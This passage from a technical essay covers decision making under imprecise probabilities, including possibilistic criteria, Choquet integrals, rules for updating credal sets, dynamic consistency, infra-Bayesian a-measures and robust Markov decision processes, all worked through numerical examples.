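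The drowning effect also violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which outcomes that two acts share shouldn't affect the choice between them. The two settings tie when both yield 0.5 with a worn spring, but if both yielded 0.9, x would score 0.8 and y would still score 0.5. Changing a shared outcome can create or break a tie, but Dubois, Marichal and colleagues show that it can't reverse a strict preference.

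Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, remove these ties with a *lexicographic refinement*, which still uses only comparisons. For the pessimistic criterion, it works as follows:

1. For each state, write down 1 − π(s) and u(s) as a pair, with the larger number first.
2. Sort each act's pairs from worst to best. Compare their first numbers, and use the second numbers to break ties.
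3. Compare the two sorted lists from the beginning. The first difference decides.

The lists for the two settings are

x: (0.5, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.9, 0)

y: (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1)

The first number in each list is the pessimistic score, so the refinement only breaks ties in the original criterion. Here x wins because its second number is 0.4 and the other act's is 0. In the same way, an act wins whenever it is at least as good as another in every state and better in some.

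The refined rankings are a special case of expected utility. In *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues extend the refinement to whole policies and explain that the probabilities and utilities involved are infinitesimal. The steps between levels are so large that no number of small advantages can outweigh a more important one.

Because of its connection to expected utility, the refinement treats equally possible states as equally probable, so its ranking of acts can depend on how finely the agent divides the states. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the spring. One act yields 0.8 if the spring is new and 0.2 if it isn't, and another yields the reverse. With two states, "new" and "not new", the refinement ranks the acts equally. If the agent splits "not new" into "worn" and "broken", the sorted utilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 for the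 first act and 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 for the second, so the agent now prefers the second. Possibility degrees were attractive partly because they avoid this dependence. Listing a pair for each utility level instead of each state also avoids it, but then acts with utilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.9) tie under total ignorance, even though the second is better in one state and equal in the others.

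### Averaging with the Choquet integral

If the degrees of possibility are upper bounds on probabilities and the utilities are real quantities, the agent can use the *Choquet integral*. Sort the utilities of an act's outcomes as u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ and set u₀ = 0. Fargier and colleagues give the cautious version as

C(u) = Σ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁) · N(u ≥ uᵢ).

The agent starts with the utility it is sure to get and adds each further increment, multiplied by the necessity of getting it. Setting x yields at least 0.1 for certain, at least 0.5 with necessity 0.8 (if the spring isn't broken) and 0.9 with necessity 0.4 (if it is new). Therefore

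C(x) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58,

C(y) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.42.

These values are also the lower expectations of x and y over the credal set for the spring. The distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in that set gives expected utilities of 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.58 for x and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.42 for y. No other distribution in the set gives x or y a lower value.

The Choquet integral equals the lower expectation for every possibility measure. An ordinary expected value is the same sum with P(u ≥ uᵢ) in place of N(u ≥ uᵢ). Since N is a lower bound on P, the Choquet integral can't exceed the lower expectation. The possibility measure is made up of masses on nested sets, and moving each mass to the state in its set where the act does worst gives a distribution whose expected value equals the Choquet integral. Under this distribution, a mass ends up in the event "u ≥ uᵢ" only if its whole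 set lies inside that event, so the event's probability equals its necessity for every i. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral is therefore a maximin agent, and the arguments for and against maximin apply to it unchanged.

The equality can fail for other credal sets. For example, the lever that pays 0, 1 or 2 with a mean of exactly 1 has a lower expectation of 1. Its lower probabilities of paying at least 1 and at least 2 are 1/2 and 0, so the Choquet integral based on them is 0.5.

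An adventurous agent can use possibility instead of necessity and get the upper expectation, which is 0.9 for x and 0.5 for y. This optimism can lead it to value a combination of two gambles above either one. In an example from Fargier and colleagues, one gamble yields 0, 2 or 9 with possibilities 0.2, 1 and 0.5, and another yields 4 or 7 with possibilities 0.4 and 1. The agent values them at 5.5 and 7, but if it has no idea which of the two it will get, it values the combination at 8.

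### Total ignorance

If the agent knows nothing about the spring, 1 − π(s) is 0 for every state, so the pessimistic score is the lowest utility. The Choquet integral also equals the lowest utility, because only the certain event has positive necessity and so only the first term remains. Both approaches therefore reduce to Wald's rule, which compares acts by their worst outcomes, and both give x and y a score of 0.1. The lexicographic refinement still prefers x, because after the ties at 0.1 and 0.5 it compares 0.9 with 0.5.

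### Rankings or quantities

With partial knowledge, the two approaches can disagree. Let a third setting, z, yield 1 with a new spring and 0.45 otherwise. Its pessimistic score is 0.45, so an agent that uses this criterion prefers a sure 0.5. The Choquet integral of z is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67, so a maximin agent prefers z. Compared with the sure 0.5, z yields 0.05 less in two states and 0.5 more in the most plausible one.

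This is sensible if the utilities measure something, such as the number of payments. If they only rank the outcomes, the agent could just as well replace 0.45 with 0.1 and 0.5 with 0.9, which would make the sure outcome worth 0.9 and z only 0.46. The sizes of the degrees of possibility also have to be meaningful, not just their order. With (1, 0.6, 0.2), x is worth 0.58, which is more than a sure 0.55. With (1, 0.9, 0.1), which ranks the springs in the same order, x is worth only 0.5, so the agent would prefer the sure 0.55.

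The ordinal criteria therefore suit an expert who can sort states and outcomes into a few classes and compare the state classes with the outcome classes, but can't say how far apart the classes are. Using these criteria means giving up trade-offs between states and, without the refinement, many obvious distinctions. The Choquet integral suits degrees that come from confidence regions or from statements such as "at least 80% sure", together with rewards in definite units. It requires more information and, like maximin, depends on a single worst distribution. Only the numerical approach directly fits an agent that aims to maximize discounted return, because adding rewards is meaningless on a scale that only ranks them.

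## Updating and consistency over time

After an agent pulls a lever or sees part of a draw, it has to revise its credal set before it chooses again. A Bayesian agent updates a single distribution with Bayes' rule. There are several candidate rules for updating a set of distributions, and Epstein and Schneider (2003) note in *Recursive multiple-priors* that researchers have reached no consensus on how to update.

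### Conditioning every distribution

*Prior-by-prior updating*, also called the generalised Bayes rule, applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set. If M is the credal set and every p in M gives the observation E a positive probability, the new set consists of p(· | E) for every p in M. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang, 2003) derives this rule from axioms on preferences.

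Of the two versions of lever B, one pays with probability 1/3 and the other, the generous version, pays with probability 2/3. Suppose the agent's initial probability w for the generous version ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. A payment is twice as likely from the generous version, so each payment doubles the odds w/(1 − w), and each failure halves them. After one payment, w lies between 0.33 and 0.89. After ten payments in a row, it lies between 0.996 and 0.9998. With enough data, the probabilities in the set converge, as those of Bayesians with different priors do.

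### Sets too wide to learn

Now let w be any value from 0 to 1. A member that starts at 0 stays at 0, and one that starts at 1 stays at 1. The updated probability varies continuously with the starting one, so the members in between still cover every value between 0 and 1. The range after a thousand payments is therefore the same as it was before the first, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Leaving out the two endpoints doesn't prevent this, because for any final probability strictly between 0 and 1, some starting probability leads to it.

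The same thing happens with a set that contains every distribution over sequences of results. For any history and any continuation, some distribution in the set gives that history positive probability and then predicts exactly that continuation. A maximin agent with this set therefore always values the next pull of lever B at 0. Soares's complaint that a maximin agent stays defensive however well things go is correct for this agent.

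Peter Walley was not troubled by this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he regarded the all-inclusive set as a trivial model of a trivial state of knowledge, and pointed out that sets close to it can learn. For example, if w starts between 0.001 and 0.999, ten payments in a row raise the lower limit to 0.51, and twenty raise it to 0.999. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the all-inclusive set is never a legitimate state of belief.

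These answers work if the agent is free to choose the set. They fit less well with the view Vallinder examines in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, that the set must include every credence function compatible with the evidence. If the agent knows nothing about the lever, no evidence excludes a w of 0.0001. Bradley asks that rational beliefs be coherent, allow learning and be insensitive to irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented, and argues that some imprecise models meet these requirements better than a single probability function does. The last two requirements are hard to satisfy together here. The set of all values of θ is the same whether it is described in terms of θ or θ², but an agent who starts with it never learns, and narrowing it enough to allow learning requires choosing a cutoff.

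### Keeping the best predictors

The main alternative keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on it. Economists call this *maximum-likelihood updating*, and Gilboa and Schmeidler studied it in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993).

Under this rule, an agent that starts with the widest set still learns, but much too fast. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the value that best predicts a payment is w = 1, so a single payment makes the agent certain that it has the generous version, just as a single failure would have made it certain that it has the other one.

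The result can also depend on how the agent groups its data. Suppose w again starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and a payment is followed by a failure. Both versions give that sequence a probability of 2/9, so if the agent processes the two observations together, every member predicts them equally well and the range stays at 0.2 to 0.8. If it processes them one at a time, the payment leaves only the member that started at 0.8, which rises to 0.89 and then falls back to 0.8 after the failure. If the failure had come first, processing them one at a time would have left the agent at 0.2.

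A compromise is to return to the original set each time and keep every member that assigned all the data so far at least some fraction, say half, of the highest probability any member assigned them. Starting from the full range, ten payments in a row then bring w to at least 0.999. This avoids both inertia and the jump to certainty, but the agent has to choose the fraction.

### Dilation

Besides inertia, prior-by-prior updating can produce *dilation*, in which an observation widens the agent's range of probabilities whatever its outcome. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect in the early 1990s.

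Let X be a toss of a fair coin and Y an independent toss of a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability q between 0 and 1. Someone tosses both out of sight and reports only whether they match. They both land heads with probability q/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − q)/2, so a match has probability 1/2 whatever q is. Therefore

P(X is heads | match) = (q/2)/(1/2) = q,

P(X is heads | no match) = ((1 − q)/2)/(1/2) = 1 − q.

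Before the report, the probability that X is heads is exactly 1/2. Afterwards it can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever of the two possible reports is given.

The philosopher Roger White thinks something must have gone wrong, because an agent that knows nothing about Y doesn't seem to learn anything about X from hearing that they match. He also appeals to the *reflection principle*, on which people's present beliefs should equal what they expect their future beliefs to be. The agent knows its probability for heads will soon be the whole interval from 0 to 1, so by this principle it should already have that interval, which is absurd for a fair coin.

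The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers both points well. A match is irrelevant to X only if q is exactly 1/2. If Y nearly always lands heads, a match is strong evidence that X did too, and an agent that knows nothing about q can't rule this out. Each member of the set satisfies reflection, since its probability of 1/2 is the average of q and 1 − q. The two future states look the same only when one reduces them to an interval, because a member that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a match gives it 0.1 after a mismatch.

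The extra width comes from the agent's ignorance about Y, which applies to X as well once the report ties X to Y. If q were known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of heads would widen only to that range. If the agent later sees Y, it will know X for certain, which would be impossible without the report.

Other writers doubt that dilation counts against sets of probabilities in particular. The Encyclopedia cites Hart and Titelbaum, who observe that learning an "if and only if" statement has unintuitive effects even with precise probabilities. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that in some models dilation also appears asymptotically, so more data doesn't always eliminate it.

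The trouble is more serious when the agent has to act. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point to a conflict with the Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. Suppose the agent can choose between a ticket that pays 10 if X is heads and a sure 4. Without the report, the ticket is worth 5 and a maximin agent takes it. After either report, the ticket's lower expectation is 0 and the agent takes the 4. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 1 to avoid hearing the report. White's objections to dilation as a state of belief have answers, but this aversion to free information is a real drawback of combining prior-by-prior updating with maximin.

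### A reversal with three colours

The same combination can make an agent abandon its plan. In an example also due to Ellsberg, one third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If k is the probability of drawing black, then k lies between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of drawing yellow is 2/3 − k.

Someone draws a ball, and the agent has to choose between a ticket on "black or yellow" and a ticket on "red or yellow", each of which pays 1 if it wins. The first wins with probability 2/3 whatever k is, and the second wins with probability 1 − k, which may be as low as 1/3. A maximin agent therefore prefers "black or yellow".

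Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, and it may reconsider. The first ticket wins only on black and the second only on red. By Bayes' rule,

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3)/(1/3 + k),  P(black | not yellow) = k/(1/3 + k).

Red has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3. The lower expectations are 1/3 and 0, so the agent switches to red. If the ball had been yellow, both tickets would have won. The agent could foresee this, yet it ends up following a policy worth 1/3 when one worth 2/3 was available. Beforehand, it would have paid up to 1/3 to stop itself from reconsidering.

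The switch happens because the worst case changes. After the news, the worst case for black is an urn with no black balls. That urn has two yellow balls for every red one, so the probability of drawing "not yellow" from it was only 1/3, compared with 1 for an urn with no yellow balls. Prior-by-prior updating still treats the two urns equally after the news.

Maximum-likelihood updating takes account of this difference. It keeps only the urn without yellow balls, on which black has probability 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent stays with its plan. But if the tickets pay nothing on yellow, the agent initially prefers red, which has a lower expectation of 1/3 against 0 for black, and the maximum-likelihood agent switches to black after the news. The prior-by-prior agent stays with its plan in this version.

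An update that depends only on the draw can't keep the agent to its plans in both versions. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choice in both, between a ticket on red and one on black. But at the start, it wanted red if yellow paid nothing and black if yellow paid 1. To keep to its plans in both versions, it must either have different preferences at the start, not reconsider, or update in a way that depends on what yellow would have paid. The three repairs below correspond to these options.

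### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that imprecise probabilities lead to bad sequences of choices even when the agent learns nothing along the way. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on a proposition H, for instance that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

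The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows that it will be offered A and, right after deciding, B. Taking both guarantees $5, so Elga claims that a perfectly rational agent will take at least one of them. Every Bayesian agent does, because A has a positive expected value when the probability of H is below 0.6, and B has one when it is above 0.4.

Suppose instead that p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A can be as low as −$5 and that of B as low as −$7.50, though either could also be well above zero. If the agent may therefore take or leave each bet, as seems natural, it may leave both and end up with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed $5.

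Elga looks for a decision rule that forbids this and objects to each kind. A strict rule, such as treating the interval as its midpoint of 0.45, makes a ticket that pays $100 if H is true worth exactly $45. Evidence too thin to justify an exact probability seems unlikely to justify an exact price. Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's beliefs, so that turning down A commits it to thinking H likely. On that view, people who put on a rain poncho should become more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

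Under a third proposal, the agent keeps its beliefs unchanged but plans to take B if it turns down A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has turned down A and is now considering B. In another, she is considering B but was never offered A. Taking B has the same consequences in both, so he thinks rationality can't require her to take it in the first situation and permit her to refuse it in the second. He makes the same objection to rules that permit each refusal individually but not both in sequence.

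Isaac Levi accepts the conclusion that Elga finds absurd and sees no obligation to judge both bets by the same distribution. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this position. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can choose reasonably over time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, finds that at least one imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker principle than Elga's. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the argument by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. One could then say that refusing both bets is wrong however the credence is made precise, although neither bet is required on every precise version.

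The argument is weaker against maximin than it first appears, because a maximin agent can look ahead. If it has taken A, it will also take B, because adding B turns a position that might be worth −$5 into a sure $5. If it has turned down A, it will turn down B as well and finish with nothing. Knowing this, it takes A. It refuses both bets only if it considers each in isolation. The argument is stronger against maximality, which allows an agent that has turned down A to refuse B too.

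The agent with the three-colour urn can foresee that it will switch to red, but it can't prevent the switch unless someone sells it a way to commit in advance.

### Rectangular sets

One repair is to allow only sets of distributions for which reversals can't occur. Epstein and Schneider assume that the agent uses maximin at every point and that its preferences depend only on what can still happen. They then require *dynamic consistency*, which means that if two plans are the same up to now, and the agent will judge one at least as good as the other whatever it learns next, it must judge that plan at least as good now.

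Their result is that preferences of this kind are dynamically consistent exactly when the agent updates prior by prior and its set is *rectangular*. For an observation with two possible answers, F and not F, a rectangular set contains every distribution of the form

m(F)·p(· | F) + m(not F)·p′(· | not F),

where m, p and p′ are any members of the set, not necessarily the same one. In other words, any view about the next observation can go with any views about what follows each answer.

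The urn's set of probabilities isn't rectangular for an agent that first learns whether the ball is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". But the two must multiply to 1/3, because a third of the balls are red, so the set doesn't contain every combination. Adding the missing combinations makes the agent consistent but discards the known proportion of red balls, since the probability of red can then be anything from 1/9 to 1. "Black or yellow" now has a lower probability of 0 and "red or yellow" still has 1/3, so the agent prefers the bet that includes red both before and after the news.

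Making the set rectangular by removing distributions instead of adding them doesn't help much. If two members assign different probabilities to "not yellow", they must also assign different probabilities to red given "not yellow", because both give red a probability of 1/3. Combining one member's probability of "not yellow" with the other's conditional probability of red would then give red a probability other than 1/3. So a rectangular set that keeps red at 1/3 contains only one distribution, and an agent who uses it is a Bayesian.

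Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed at 1/3 and the probability of black given "not red" can take any value.

This restriction makes planning much easier. The agent can freely choose its beliefs about the next observation after each history, and exactly one rectangular set fits them. It can then calculate a plan's value backwards from the last step, taking the worst case at each step. Planning with set-valued transition probabilities relies on the same property.

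The restriction is reasonable if the environment can vary from step to step. It is harder to accept for lever B, whose chance θ is fixed but unknown, between 0.3 and 0.8. Adding the missing combinations turns a fixed θ into one that an opponent may reset before every pull, and then no amount of data narrows the range for the next pull. To learn, an agent has to build the narrowing into its one-step beliefs. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but they prefer it to leaving open what an agent does when its earlier and later preferences conflict.

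### Committing to a policy

The agent can also keep its original set, choose the policy with the highest lower expectation at the start, and follow it without reconsidering. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy describes this as a way to work with ordinary convex sets, since updating every distribution would make the agent depart from its best policy. With the three-colour urn, the agent commits to black and gets 2/3. With the two coins, it commits to the ticket on heads and has no reason to avoid the report. With the two-colour urn, it sticks to its coin toss between the two opposite tickets.

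Kosoy's clearest example of the conflict is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, an imaginary perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected profit of $499,950. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen gains nothing by paying.

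A commitment has to cover everything that might happen. With two levers and two possible results, a deterministic plan fixes one choice for each sequence of results the agent might see, which makes 31 choices for five rounds and 1,023 for ten. There are about two billion such plans for five rounds alone. The agent also needs a reason to stick to the plan when it would rather not. Defenders of *resolute choice*, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, argue that people who keep to their plans do better at satisfying their desires. Elga doubts that this is enough. He thinks that if Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

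### Carrying the other branches along

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of Kosoy and Alexander Appel, offers a way to update step by step without overturning the original plan. It replaces each distribution in the set with an *affine measure*, or *a-measure*. In the simple finite version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe, this is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant offset. Its value for a payoff function f is

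λE_μ[f] + b.

For each policy, the agent finds the lowest such value over its set, and it chooses the policy for which this is highest. In an ordinary credal set, every λ is 1 and every b is 0, so these terms have no effect until the agent observes something.

Let L be 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and let g be the payoff on the branches that the observation rules out. Writing μ(f) for E_μ[f], the update is

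(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The first part keeps the probabilities μ assigned to histories that fit the observation, without rescaling them to sum to 1, so a distribution that predicted the observation badly ends up with little weight. The second part adds to the offset the utility the agent expected in the branches that did not occur. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the scale tracks the initial probability of the agent's present branch, and the offset tracks expected utility in the other branches.

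In the three-colour urn, L marks "not yellow", and g is 1 because both tickets pay 1 on yellow. For the distribution with probability k of black, the update leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and k on black, and it adds the probability of yellow, 2/3 − k, to the offset. Red is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − k) = 1 − k, and black is worth k + (2/3 − k) = 2/3. At the two ends of the set this gives:

| Probability of black, k | Offset | Value of red | Value of black |
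|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Black scores 2/3 and red scores 1/3, the same as at the start, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the tickets pay nothing on yellow, the offset is 0 throughout. Red then scores 1/3 and black scores 0, which again matches the original preference.

This works for any observation. Let f be the payoff of a complete plan that agrees with g on the branches ruled out. After the update, its value under the a-measure is

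λμ(Lf) + b + λμ((1 − L)g) = λμ(f) + b,

which is the value it had before. The lowest value over the set is therefore also the same, and so is the ranking of all plans that share those branches.

A final step rescales the set so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1. This subtracts the same constant from every value and divides by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking. If the set contains a single distribution, the step removes the offset and scales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and the result is ordinary Bayesian updating.

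The calculation also stays manageable because the update is linear, so it creates no new corners in the set, and Aryal and colleagues store only the corners that can affect a lowest value. For the urn, the two corners in the table are enough.

### Beliefs that depend on payoffs

Two agents can start with the same credal set for the urn, see the same draw, and still bet differently. If one holds tickets that pay on yellow and the other holds tickets that don't, then after learning that the ball isn't yellow, the first bets on black and the second on red. Neither can say how probable red is without mentioning what it would have received on yellow. Someone who wants beliefs to be a record of the evidence that agents can share and compare will find this hard to accept. This dependence on the yellow payoff also violates Epstein and Schneider's axiom that only what can still happen matters, and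 Elga's objection about Sally applies to it directly.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, offer another repair with this feature. They keep ordinary distributions instead of a-measures and apply Bayes' rule to only some of them, chosen according to the agent's preferences. They present their rules as the first to reconcile typical choices in Ellsberg's problems with dynamic consistency. In the urn, an agent whose tickets pay on yellow could keep only the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. The lower probability would then be 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent would stay with its plan.

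One's view of the agent's first choice determines whether the dependence counts as a defect. The agent liked "black or yellow" because fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so the two parts hedge each other. If that was a good reason, it applied to the policy as a whole, and learning that the ball isn't yellow doesn't make the policy worse. An agent that cares about how its policy performs over everything that might have happened should therefore keep to it. But anyone who thinks a choice should depend only on its remaining consequences will regard the hedge as worthless once yellow is ruled out, and must either accept the reversal or, like a Bayesian, give up the original preference.

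It can also be hard in practice to determine g. With the urn it was easy, because yellow paid 1 whatever the agent did. In the problem with the two coins, g depends on what the agent would have chosen in the branch that didn't occur. If the coins match and the agent would have taken the ticket on heads after a mismatch, the offset is 5(1 − q). The ticket is now worth 5q + 5(1 − q) = 5, while the sure 4 is worth 2 + 5(1 − q), which can be as low as 2, so the agent takes the ticket. If the coins match and the agent would have taken the sure 4 after a mismatch, the offset is 2. The ticket is then worth 5q + 2, which can also be as low as 2, while the sure 4 is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so the agent takes the sure 4.

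The update keeps an agent to whichever of the two plans g comes from, even though taking the ticket in both cases is worth 5 and taking the sure amount in both cases is worth only 4. The agent therefore has to find a good plan before the update can keep it to one.

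## Planning when transition probabilities are known only up to a set

When the set is rectangular, an agent can plan backwards one step at a time. In a Markov decision process, this is practical even when the process never ends.

### Go or stop

An agent can stop or go. Stopping gives a reward of 0.86 immediately and ends the process. Going takes one round and reaches a goal worth 1 with probability p; otherwise the agent stays where it was. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent's best estimate of p is 0.75, but p could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

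If the agent keeps going until it arrives, its expected return v satisfies v = 0.9[p + (1 − p)v], which gives

v = 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

For p = 0.75 this is 0.871, so an agent that trusts its estimate goes. For p = 0.6 it is 0.844, so an agent that plans for the worst case stops. The two choices are equally good when p is about 0.683. Stopping is worth 0.011 less than going if the true p is 0.75, and going is worth 0.016 less than stopping if it is 0.6.

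### The robust Bellman equation

A *robust Markov decision process*, or robust MDP, replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with a set of transition functions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the robust expected return of a policy as its lowest expected return over this set. The agent seeks the policy with the highest robust expected return, which applies the maximin rule to whole policies. In *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the rewards can also vary within the set, but here the agent knows them.

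Suppose that each state s and action a has its own set P(s, a) of distributions over the next state, and that any choice from one set can go with any choice from the others. Let V(s) be the highest return the agent can guarantee from s. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that V satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

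The right-hand side is called a *backup*. For each action, it finds the distribution that gives the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. It then takes the action for which this lowest sum is highest. In the example, the equation is

V = max{0.86, min over p of 0.9[p + (1 − p)V]}.

The solution is V = 0.86, because going once more would then guarantee only 0.9(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.86) = 0.850.

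The worst distribution depends on V. If the reward for stopping were 1.2, arriving at the goal would be worse than waiting, and the worst value of p would be 0.9. The agent therefore can't pick the worst transition probabilities in advance and then solve an ordinary planning problem.

The proof treats the minimum as the choice of an adversary that sees the policy. Under rectangularity, the adversary's current choice does not limit its later ones, so the worst case for the whole future splits into the worst case for the next step and the worst case for everything after it. Iyengar took this condition from Epstein and Schneider and stresses that without it, the equation's solution may not equal the value the agent can guarantee. Rectangularity also means that the agent needs neither memory nor randomisation, since some policy that assigns one action to each state is optimal (or, with infinitely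 many actions, as close to optimal as one likes).

The adversary may choose a new p every time the agent acts, although in many applications p is fixed but unknown. Iyengar shows that a policy that always takes the same action in the same state has the same worst-case value in both cases. The agent can't raise the guarantee by learning p along the way either, because one process in the set has the worst distribution at every state and action, and no policy earns more than V in that process. Learning helps only if the real process is better than this worst one.

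### Solving the equation

*Value iteration* starts with any guess for V, such as 0 in every state, and applies the backup repeatedly. It works because each backup brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For a fixed action and a fixed distribution, their averages also differ by at most d, and the backup multiplies these averages by γ, so the backed-up values differ by at most γd. Taking the lowest value over a set of distributions can't increase the largest difference, and neither can taking the highest over the actions, so the guesses differ by at most γd after one backup.

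A map with this property is called a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, which here is V, and each backup multiplies the error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9 and the first guess is off by at most 1, then 66 backups bring the error below 0.001. For an agent that always goes, starting from a guess of 0, the worst-case values are 0.54, 0.734, 0.804 and 0.830, and they approach 0.844. This is faster than the guarantee because the agent stays in place at most 40% of the time, so each backup multiplies the error by 0.36.

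The extra work is finding the worst distribution. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, give an algorithm whose worst-case complexity matches that of the ordinary recursion, and conclude that robustness adds practically no computation. Iyengar's running times show a moderate slowdown. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, both versions needed about 150 backups, but the robust version took almost 9 seconds and the ordinary one less than 5. With 2,000 states, the robust version took 650 seconds and the ordinary one 136. Iyengar calls these results preliminary, and the code wasn't optimised.

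One standard method doesn't carry over. Linear programming can solve an ordinary Markov decision process, but the corresponding robust problem isn't convex.

### When the best policy must randomise

An agent is in a room with two exits. One is locked, and the agent doesn't know which. The open exit leads to a goal worth 1 in the next round, while trying the locked one leaves the agent in the room. The discount factor is again 0.9.

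If the agent describes each exit separately, it can say only that the left exit may be locked and that the right exit may be locked. These two statements define a *state-action rectangular* set, the kind used so far. The set includes the case in which both exits are locked, so the agent can guarantee nothing.

A *state-rectangular* set has one component for each state instead of one for each state and action. It can encode the fact that exactly one exit is open, but it still allows the lock to move between rounds. A policy that always picks the same exit guarantees nothing, because that exit may be locked every time. An agent that picks an exit by tossing a fair coin each round succeeds half the time wherever the lock is, so its value satisfies v = 0.9(0.5 + 0.5v), which gives v ≈ 0.818. As with the coin toss between two opposite tickets on an urn, this works only if the lock's position doesn't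 depend on how the coin lands.

*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) reports the general result for state-rectangular sets that are convex and compact. The agent still doesn't need memory, but it may need to randomise. The robust Bellman equation therefore maximises over probability distributions over actions instead of over single actions.

If the lock never moves, the agent should also use its memory. It can toss a coin to choose the first exit and switch if that fails. It then arrives after one round or two with equal probability, which is worth (0.9 + 0.81)/2 = 0.855. The set describing this situation isn't rectangular at all, since the lock's position in one round fixes its position in every other.

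### Two linked gates

Rectangular sets also leave out links between states. Suppose the agent has to pass two gates in sequence and gets a reward of 1 if it passes both and 0 otherwise. The gates share a power supply, so the easier the first is to pass, the harder the second. The agent passes the first with probability θ and the second with probability 1.5 − θ, for some θ between 0.6 and 0.9.

The chance of passing both gates is θ(1.5 − θ), which is lowest at θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.9, where it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With two rounds of discounting, the attempt is worth at least 0.437. A rectangular set keeps only the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 for each gate, so the worst case is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the attempt seems to be worth only 0.292. If the agent could get 0.4 by turning back, it would do so because of a case it knows is impossible.

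Keeping such links makes planning much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that for general sets, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. A logic puzzle shows how the difficulty arises. Given true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z", the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true.

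One can turn this into a process in which the agent makes no choices. The process picks a clause at random and visits one state for each of its three parts. In the state for "x" it escapes with probability θ_x, and in the state for "not y" it escapes with probability 1 − θ_y. If it never escapes, the agent receives a reward of 1. Each θ can take any value from 0 to 1 but must be the same wherever its variable appears.

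If some assignment makes every clause true, setting each θ to 0 or 1 to match it makes the process escape every time, so the worst-case return is 0. If there is no such assignment, every choice of the θs leaves some chance of a reward. A θ between 0 and 1 amounts to choosing that variable's truth value at random, and each resulting assignment makes at least one clause false. Deciding whether the worst case is 0 is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle, which is a standard NP-hard problem. With a rectangular set the calculation is trivial, because every state can have its own escape probability of 1, which makes the worst case 0 whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

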